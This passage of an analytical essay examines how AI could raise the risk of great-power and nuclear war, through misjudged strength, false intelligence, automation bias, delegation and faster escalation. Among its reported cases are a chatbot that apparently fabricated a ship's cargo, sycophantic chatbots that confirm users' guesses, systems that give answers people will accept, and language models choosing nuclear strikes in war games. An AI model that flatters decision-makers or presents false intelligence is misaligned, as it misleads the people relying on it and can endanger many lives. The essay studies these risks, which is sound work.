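Fearon himself sees some danger. He considers a planned first strike unlikely because few leaders would think the benefit justified the risk. He thinks the danger is more likely to come from each side's fear that the other will strike first, either in an intense crisis or in the first stage of a war, and he accepts that any improvement in first-strike weapons can make that fear worse. He recommends making retaliatory forces more secure.

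Pimpale also concedes that if AI weakens today's forces, governments will build new ones to restore the threat of retaliation, which could be dangerous as well as expensive. Some purchases, such as quieter submarines, would calm a crisis because they give their owner less reason to panic and the enemy nothing new to attack. But he expects frightened governments to take steps that would make a crisis worse, such as enlarging their arsenals, threatening each other's satellites and preparing to launch on warning, which would leave leaders less time to decide. Extra missiles in vulnerable silos would be particularly dangerous, since their owner would feel pressure to fire them before losing them.

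Horowitz thinks a government's confidence in its second strike will also affect how it uses AI. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can keep people in charge and wait for better information, but one that doubts its forces would survive has more reason to let machines speed up its response, even if it knows they make mistakes.

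## Misjudging a rival's strength and acting on false reports

A mistaken belief about a disarming strike is an extreme case of an older problem that political scientists call mutual optimism, in which two governments each expect to do better in a war than the other thinks they would. If their estimates are far enough apart, no peaceful settlement will satisfy both.

A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, but B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it demands at least 0.6. B puts its own chance at 0.6 and expects 0.5 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.5. No split meets both conditions. If A's true chance is 0.55, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 would be better than war for both sides, but at least one government would reject any given share in that range.

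Bargaining fails in this way whenever the gap between the two estimates exceeds the combined costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. Modest overconfidence on both sides can be enough. At these costs, bargaining between two evenly matched states would fail if each overrated its own chances by slightly more than 0.1.

Mutual optimism could explain a war that both sides expect to stay limited, but not a deliberate nuclear war. If a nuclear war would cost each side 0.9, the combined cost is 1.8, and two estimates of a probability can't differ by more than 1. Suppose instead that limited fighting would cost each side 0.1, that nuclear escalation would add 0.8, and that the two sides' estimates differ by 0.3. That gap exceeds the combined cost of limited fighting, which is 0.2, so a deal is possible only if each side sees at least about a 6 per cent chance of escalation.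 A government that expects its rival to back down first may put the chance lower.

Two governments that had the same information and reasoned well should arrive at similar estimates of their odds in a war. When their estimates stay apart, the usual reason is private information, as in Fearon's example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese commanders thought they had about an even chance, while most Russian leaders expected an easy victory. Japan could hardly correct the Russians, because its plans relied partly on surprise and they had no reason to believe a boast.

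### Why AI strength is hard to judge

AI is harder to count than missiles because the progress that matters is in data, code and private computing clusters, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains in the Perry World House and RAND collection. Companies do most of the work, and their plans may not match what their governments intend.

Computing power is the easiest part to measure. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks governments can make a fair guess at how much a rival has. But one country may secretly control a data centre in another, and outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware. If two countries each run 100,000 identical chips and one has algorithms that are three times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 300,000 chips, and satellite photographs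 won't show the difference.

Even a state that correctly estimated how capable a rival's AI was would not know how much it would help in a war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps find and choose targets, to do the work of more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003 with only 20. American forces have since used Maven heavily against Iran. A Chinese planner can learn something from its use so far, but not how well it would work against an enemy that jammed its sensors and hacked its networks.

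A state that proves its strength in cyberweapons is especially likely to lose some of it, because a flaw in an enemy's software is useful only until the enemy finds out about it. Kreps adds that a state can disclose code selectively. It might publish only the tests on which its models do well. A weak state can do this too, so its rivals will discount the results.

Espionage may help a government judge its rival's strength more accurately, because it can test a stolen AI model instead of guessing what the model can do. Weak security at AI companies, though usually a reason for alarm, could therefore reduce this kind of misjudgment.

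### Long uncertainty or rapid change

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are to building it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly, provided that governments can roughly follow each other's progress. She also expects AGI to help keep the peace, because governments could use it to forecast the effects of a blockade or sanctions. If they agreed on methods, they would enter a crisis with more similar expectations.

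Such forecasts could bring estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 closer together if the two governments disagreed because they reasoned differently. They would narrow the gap less if it came from a secret weapon, because the weapon's owner would have to reveal it to close the gap.

Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. Companies used to hold some models back for months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor weakened its own. Brundage expects similar pressure on armies. The Cold War military balance became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas AI could change the balance in weeks or months.

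Faster AI progress also makes intelligence go out of date sooner. Suppose a government's picture of its rival is always six months old. If the rival's AI doubles in strength every two years, it is about 19 per cent stronger than it looks. If it doubles every three months, it is four times as strong as it looks.

A fast race may therefore be more dangerous in any given year, but it lasts for fewer years. If a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years, with a 1 per cent chance of war in each, the total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 per cent. A two-year approach is safer overall only if its yearly risk stays below about 9.6 per cent. With these invented figures, Kreps is right unless speed raises the yearly risk more than about tenfold, in which case Brundage is right.

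Kreps's argument also depends on governments being open with each other while they race. She admits this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She suggests small steps, such as tracking chips and energy use. In 2025 she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to his timetable. The faster pace would shorten the period she fears, but also leaves less time to build the openness she is counting on.

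### The Chinese ship

Governments can also be wrong about a single fact, such as a ship's cargo. In 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a false report that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts. The report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

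*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and officials called off the operation only after they looked more closely at the evidence and found the mistake.

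Almost all of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them say that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and another source say that military planes were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how bad the mistake was. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

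Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter referred to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. It relied on press reports, and the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened.

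The claim that the episode nearly caused a war is one person's judgement, and an earlier case suggests some caution about it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding in the middle of another war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted, but both governments would still have had to make several more bad decisions before they were at war.

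The chatbot named the wrong cargo. The analyst relied on that answer without checking it well enough, and the military circulated a report without anyone properly examining its basis. Commanders began an operation based on the report, though people caught the mistake in time. CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output.

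An analyst could make the same mistake with a fairly good system. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a system detects 99 per cent of those ships but also flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. Among a million ships, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999. An officer who heard that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might send a boarding party, although the alarm had only about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

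Old data can do as much damage as a bad model. The senators also asked about an American strike in Minab, Iran, that reportedly hit a school. According to Military Times, people briefed on the early findings told CNN that US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's main AI project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In 1999, with no AI involved, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. The bombing killed three people and caused a serious crisis with a nuclear power.

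### Trusting the machine too much

People may accept a machine's output with too little checking, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it came from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile crews killed three people after the system misidentified aircraft. The crews tended to leave the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

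The largest experiment on this question used members of the public, not soldiers or officials. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to look at each of ten aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After most answers, the experimenters showed them a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong and attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer, and did so about 23 per cent of the time.

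Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it more than those who knew the least or the most. This suggests that a short training course could make officers more gullible than no course at all. But they counted how often people took the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. The figures were about 8 and 18 per cent when counting only the rounds where the advice was wrong and adjusting for age, skill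 and other differences. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group switched almost equally often for both.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but that figure is probably far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, we would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 that the paper counts. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer did not mean rejecting advice.

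The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a case like the Chinese ship. The researchers tested the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. More importantly, a cadet could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide in a few seconds, while an analyst reading a fluent paragraph about a ship's cargo has no such quick check. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standing orders could require personnel to trust a system more than it deserves, in which case individual good sense would not help much.

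Better AI may not reduce the number of errors that get through, because people check reliable systems less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people were more likely to miss an aid's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors. One answer in 100 is then an uncaught error. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but its users relax and catch just 10 per cent of the errors, the figure falls only to 0.9 in 100, even though the system makes a fifth as many errors. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also warns that AI in nuclear command systems could give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

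### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested its effects on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Many people who try puzzles of this kind start with something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, each participant told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were of it, and the chatbot supplied another sequence. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

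| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even numbers from a random list | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and the two chatbots raised confidence by a similar amount. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since people with the flattering chatbot did at least as well as people with the ordinary one.

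Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this could happen even to a perfectly rational person who did not know how the chatbot chose its examples. Suppose a participant thinks that "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that the sequence 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrower rule. If the chatbot picked sequences without regard to the participant's guess, seeing this one should raise the odds on the narrower rule to 10 to 1, and a second like it should raise them to 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. But if the chatbot picks sequences to fit the guess, it would show the same ones whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either rule and the odds should stay even.

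This was a short online puzzle that most participants finished in under six minutes, which is very different from a cabinet meeting. More people dropped out of the random-list group than out of the others before giving a final confidence rating. But Batista and Griffiths describe other studies with similar results on more realistic questions. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and that people preferred those chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that after talking to an agreeable chatbot, people in personal disputes were surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile.

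A president who asks for signs that a rival's army is weak could therefore get a series of true reports and become far too confident. If the rival's leader did the same, both could easily overrate their chances by 0.1, which was enough to rule out a deal in the opening example. But leaders have always had human flatterers too, and a dictator whose generals fear him might hear more bad news from an ordinary chatbot than from them.

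### Fake messages and planted evidence

Governments deceived each other long before AI existed. In July 1870, during the dispute over the Spanish throne, Otto von Bismarck received a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador. He shortened it so that it seemed to describe an insult, and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. The French government had its own reasons for wanting a confrontation, but the edited telegram helped inflame the public and made it harder for the government to back down.

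AI makes it easier to impersonate officials and allows more people to try. In 2008, just after the terrorist attack on Mumbai, somebody claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, and the minister later denied making the call. A caller can now copy a minister's voice from recordings of speeches. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers. A terrorist group could use a convincing fake during a crisis to try to provoke a war between two nuclear powers.

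So far such fakes have done little damage in war. In March 2022 a video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly exposed it with his own video. Governments can also check a suspicious message by calling back or looking at satellite images. Fakes are most dangerous when there is no time to check them, or when the public has seen them and demands a response. They could also make people doubt real messages. If a leader phoned a rival in a crisis to say that a missile launch was an accident, the rival might think the call was fake.

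Someone trying to deceive a rival country could target its AI instead of its leaders. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case reportedly mixed public information with secret intercepts. If analysts commonly use chatbots this way, an enemy could plant a false cargo list on a shipping website, and the chatbot could include it in a classified report.

### The Iraq war

The United States went to war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and AI played no part in the mistake. That February the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. The CIA could not question him before the war because German intelligence controlled access to him. Energy Department experts also doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had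 bought were for enriching uranium, but other agencies overruled them. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

As with the Chinese ship, officials passed on a claim they had not properly checked, and it gained authority as it moved up. But Curveball's story took about three years to get from his first interviews to the Security Council, which gave officials plenty of time to raise doubts, and some did. A chatbot can produce a similar claim in seconds, and an analyst using one can produce dozens in a day. An AI-generated report may be no less reliable than Curveball's, but AI greatly increases the number of reports that somebody has to check.

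Saddam Hussein added to the confusion by staying vague about having got rid of his chemical and biological weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear that he still had some. This kind of bluff makes mutual optimism possible, though here it made a weak state look dangerous.

It is less clear that the false intelligence caused the war. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active weapons programme by the following March, when the United States invaded anyway. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Iraq also could not strike back at American cities. Because China could, American officials would have much more reason to check before acting, as they eventually did with the ship.

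### What an accurate adviser would fix

An AI that misreads a ship's cargo may still be benign, just as a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may still be trying to help. A flattering AI is less clearly benign. Brundage notes that AI systems sometimes produce what they expect people to accept as a solution instead of solving the problem. A system that told a general what he wanted to hear to win his approval would be deceiving him, and so would not be benign. But a chatbot can mislead someone without that motive. In the puzzle experiment, the chatbot told to fit its examples to people's guesses was also supposed to show only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead them with genuine examples. A benign system could likewise mislead a leader with genuine evidence if he asked only for evidence on one side.

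An accurate AI adviser would remove most of the false reports. It would have told the analyst that it couldn't identify the ship's cargo, or that the cargo was unlikely to include nuclear parts. It would include the evidence against a leader's favourite theory and point out a likely fake. Trusting it would then be sensible, and algorithm aversion would become the greater danger. But it still could not stop a forged video from enraging the public.

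Mutual optimism would be harder to remove, because the adviser can't report what a rival has hidden. Suppose A may have a secret weapon. A's chance of winning is 0.7 with it and 0.4 without it. A knows whether the weapon exists, but B's adviser can only estimate, correctly on the evidence available, a 10 per cent chance that it does. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, and B has to make one final offer.

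If B offers 0.6, A accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.3, an unarmed A accepts, because fighting is worth only 0.3 to it, and B keeps 0.7. But an A that has the weapon refuses and fights, leaving B with an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. On average, the low offer is worth this much to B:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

This is much better than 0.4, so an accurate adviser serving only B's interests would recommend the low offer despite its 10 per cent chance of war. The advice would change only if the chance that the weapon existed rose above 60 per cent. A could try to prevent the war by announcing its weapon, but it would make the same announcement if it didn't have one. If each side would instead lose 0.9 by going to war, A would accept any offer rather than fight, even if it had the weapon, so B could make the low offer without risking war.

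## Less time to decide and more decisions handed to machines

American officers called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they had time to recheck the evidence. Faster sensors, faster weapons and automated responses could take away that time, and with it many of the chances leaders now have to stop a small clash from escalating.

### How a small war grows

The American strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs and six thresholds (Harvard Crimson, 1965). The ladder starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends at "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. In *On Escalation*, Kahn argued that leaders face choices at every rung. He thought nuclear annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident, but that nations might choose to escalate towards it. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes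 that he offered the ladder as an aid to thinking and did not expect every crisis to follow it.

Schelling gave chance a larger role. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window, and makes the threat believable by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Neither man wants a crash, but one becomes more likely the longer the car speeds. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and he thought limited war between great powers worked the same way. Each side frightens the other with the possibility that the fighting will get out of hand, even though neither would choose all-out war. Getting through one such crisis doesn't show that the next is safe, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

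The tactic takes time, because the hitchhiker must understand the threat and get rid of the gun, and then the driver must slow down. It also requires danger that rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver could not use speed as a threat.

Suppose that each exchange of fire in a limited war has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a major war, and that diplomats need 24 hours to arrange a ceasefire. If the two sides exchange fire every six hours, the risk before the ceasefire is

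1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.04

If automated weapons allow an exchange every 15 minutes, it is

1 − 0.99<sup>96</sup> ≈ 0.62

Such frequent exchanges would probably be smaller, and each might be less dangerous, but each would have to be about 24 times less dangerous to cancel out the effect of speed.

A conventional war can also become nuclear if it destroys part of a country's nuclear forces. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a large conventional war could push leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted. His example was NATO's northern flank, where the Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines. NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines there might also have sunk missile submarines, and Moscow could have concluded that a disarming attack had begun. This is inadvertent escalation, and an American hunt for Chinese attack submarines in the bastions would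 carry the same danger.

Weapons that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead add to the problem. The Atlantic Council (2021) describes two theoretical ways this could happen. A country whose dual-purpose missiles come under conventional attack may fear that a nuclear attack will follow. Or it may see an enemy prepare such missiles for conventional use and assume they carry nuclear warheads.

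Recent experience is somewhat reassuring. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to mistake the raid for the start of a disarming strike. Russia could not be as sure about a similar raid by the United States.

### A clash at sea

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which small boats of the Chinese maritime militia crowd around an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The president approves using a new AI weapon to protect the ships, and it misfires and kills some of the militia's crew. The table continues the story with invented details.

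| Step | Pause with slower systems | With faster systems |
|---|---|---|
| Militia boats approach the carrier | Officers watch and radio the boats for an hour | Software flags the boats as a threat in seconds, and the captain feels pressed to act |
| The American weapon kills crew members | Chinese officers ask whether it was an accident | Coastal missile batteries already have the ships' positions and orders to return fire |
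| Chinese missiles hit a ship | Washington spends a day debating its reply | Software lists the launchers within minutes, and commanders want to hit them before they move |
| American missiles hit the launchers | Beijing finds out whether it has lost any nuclear missiles | Chinese commanders lose launchers faster than they can get reports on them |

The second pause is probably the most valuable, because an explanation could still end the crisis at that point. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. China held the crew for 11 days while diplomats argued over the wording of a letter of regret, then released them. If either country's missile batteries had had standing orders to retaliate for the loss of an aircraft, the diplomats might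 never have had the chance to negotiate.

Posen's worry was the fourth step. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American commander trying to protect a carrier could destroy part of China's nuclear force without meaning to.

Leaders would still have some time to decide, because AI can't make ships and missiles travel much faster. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles would still take hours and a ground invasion at least days. He expected it would be 30 or 40 years before physical fighting became too fast for people to manage. But he thinks attackers and defenders will have to hand control to machines much sooner in cyberspace, where attacks can take down a country's networks in seconds.

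Scharre calls the worst outcome a "flash war," after the flash crashes in which trading programs send share prices plunging within minutes. Nobody can pause a war the way stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply.

Automated systems can escalate a conflict without malfunctioning. In 2011, two online booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook to about $23.7 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price just below the first's. Both programs worked as their owners had set them up, and the price doubled about every three rounds until somebody noticed. Two navies could get into the same kind of loop if each side's systems answered an attack with slightly more force than the other had used.

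### Why leaders might delegate

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could enter the decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a machine takes an action that starts a war, such as firing back at another country's underwater drone or retaliating for a cyberattack. A decision-support system only gives forecasts or recommendations, and people still decide. Erskine and Miller expect existing kinds of AI to play a direct part in these decisions soon.

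Scharre says senior American commanders strongly prefer to keep people involved in decisions because they know that machines make mistakes. But they may worry that their rivals feel differently. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopt machines that make faster but worse decisions.

Suppose that a navy that waits for human approval would lose 10 in a clash with an automated rival, but nothing extra against a rival that also waits. Automating prevents that loss but creates a risk of accidents with an expected cost of 2. If r is the chance that the rival has already automated, the navy should automate when

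10r > 2, which means r > 0.2

A navy can count its rival's ships but can't see whether the software on them waits for an officer's approval. Two navies that had not automated such decisions could therefore both do so because each thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the other already had.

Short warning times are a second reason to hand decisions to machines. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew can't deal with several at once. Nuclear warning times may now be shrinking. Singer points to boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then steer through the atmosphere, so defenders detect them later than ordinary missiles. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and Singer says these weapons cut that to less than ten.

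Suppose it takes four minutes to confirm an alarm, three to brief the president and five to get an order to the missile crews. Those steps take 12 minutes, so a 25-minute warning leaves 13 for the decision and a nine-minute warning leaves none. AI could also help. If it cut the 12 minutes to six, a nine-minute warning would leave the president three minutes to decide, although he would be relying on AI to confirm the attack. Scharre agrees there is a legitimate case for using automation to give leaders more time.

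The pressure is weaker than it looks from these figures, since a leader with secure missile submarines can wait for the first explosion before deciding. Warning times were also very short during the Cold War, when Soviet submarines off the American coast could have hit Washington in roughly ten minutes.

Leaders may also delegate decisions to AI because they have come to trust it in other settings. Erskine and Miller note that people already rely on it in courts, hospitals and aircraft. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI while striking more than 10,000 targets, according to Singer. A general who has seen a system correctly find fuel trucks a thousand times may believe its warning that an enemy is about to launch. But those successes are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a surprise nuclear attack, which has never happened, or against an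 enemy skilled enough to feed it false data.

Erskine and Miller also suggest that leaders may treat a machine as if it could reason about right and wrong because doing so makes it easier to shift blame onto it.

### False alarms and Stanislav Petrov

Missile warning has the same problem as the search for nuclear parts among a million ships. Suppose a real attack comes in 1 of every 10,000 warning periods, and the system again catches 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the quiet periods. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would then be real. These figures aren't estimates for any real system. If each period lasted a day, they would mean a nuclear attack about every 27 years and three or four false alarms every year.

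A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two programs that analyse the same satellite pictures wouldn't count as two sensors, because the same misleading picture could fool both. If the second sensor were as accurate as the first, a second alarm would raise the chance of a real attack from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If it detected nothing, the chance would fall back to 1 in 10,000. But somebody has to wait for the second report to get this benefit.

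The political situation matters as much as the equipment. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in any one period might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single alarm from the same system would then have a 50 per cent chance of being right. In the earlier example of two frightened governments, a leader struck first once the chance of an enemy attack passed 40 per cent. An alarm that an officer could safely ignore in peacetime might therefore be enough to start a war in a crisis.

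One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks before. According to Scharre, Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and didn't entirely trust it. He also thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He called the radar operators, who saw nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as the flash of missile launches.

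Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so he may not have prevented a war single-handedly. But he had a few minutes to judge the alarm, and he used knowledge from outside the warning system to do it. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

That is less obviously true of modern AI. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that a language model might have learned enough about nuclear strategy to flag an attack of only five missiles as odd. Scharre agreed that it might, but asked how reliably, since nobody can train or test it on real surprise attacks. He would rather use an AI to argue that an alarm is false, for instance by checking whether someone had loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket.

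The Soviet Union also tried to use a computer to predict an American attack. Its VRYAN system collected possible signs of preparations, such as larger stocks in blood banks and the movements of senior officials. But the KGB judged its agents partly on how much they reported, so they filed worthless reports, a problem that a better computer alone could not have fixed.

### Language models in simulated crises

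In February 2026, newspapers reported that AI models playing war games had used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

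At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which went on for 40 turns without getting past nuclear warnings. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or something close to it. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it made strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
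|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Reports of the study sometimes confuse two different results. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which by coincidence was also 95 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents made its choices more extreme.

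Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models and typically escalated no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The rules of the game encouraged much of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated further on each turn, so a player that launched an all-out attack gained ground unless its rival did the same that turn. The instructions in one scenario said that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". In another, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win everything. An obedient adviser that accepted those premises would often recommend escalation. A frightened government might give a real system similar premises.

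Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more common than counting by decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, written by specialists, and asked each question five times. In the questions about crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Most of these were threats, and the highest rate of actual use was 1.9 per cent. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it:

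1 − 0.981<sup>31</sup> ≈ 0.45

The answers were also unstable. When researchers asked the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models favoured nuclear options most when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when researchers had them reason in Japanese. In the game described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one country had nuclear weapons, so it could use them without fear of retaliation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations that mostly ended in stalemate or hard bargaining, and when nuclear weapons appeared, their use was usually limited.

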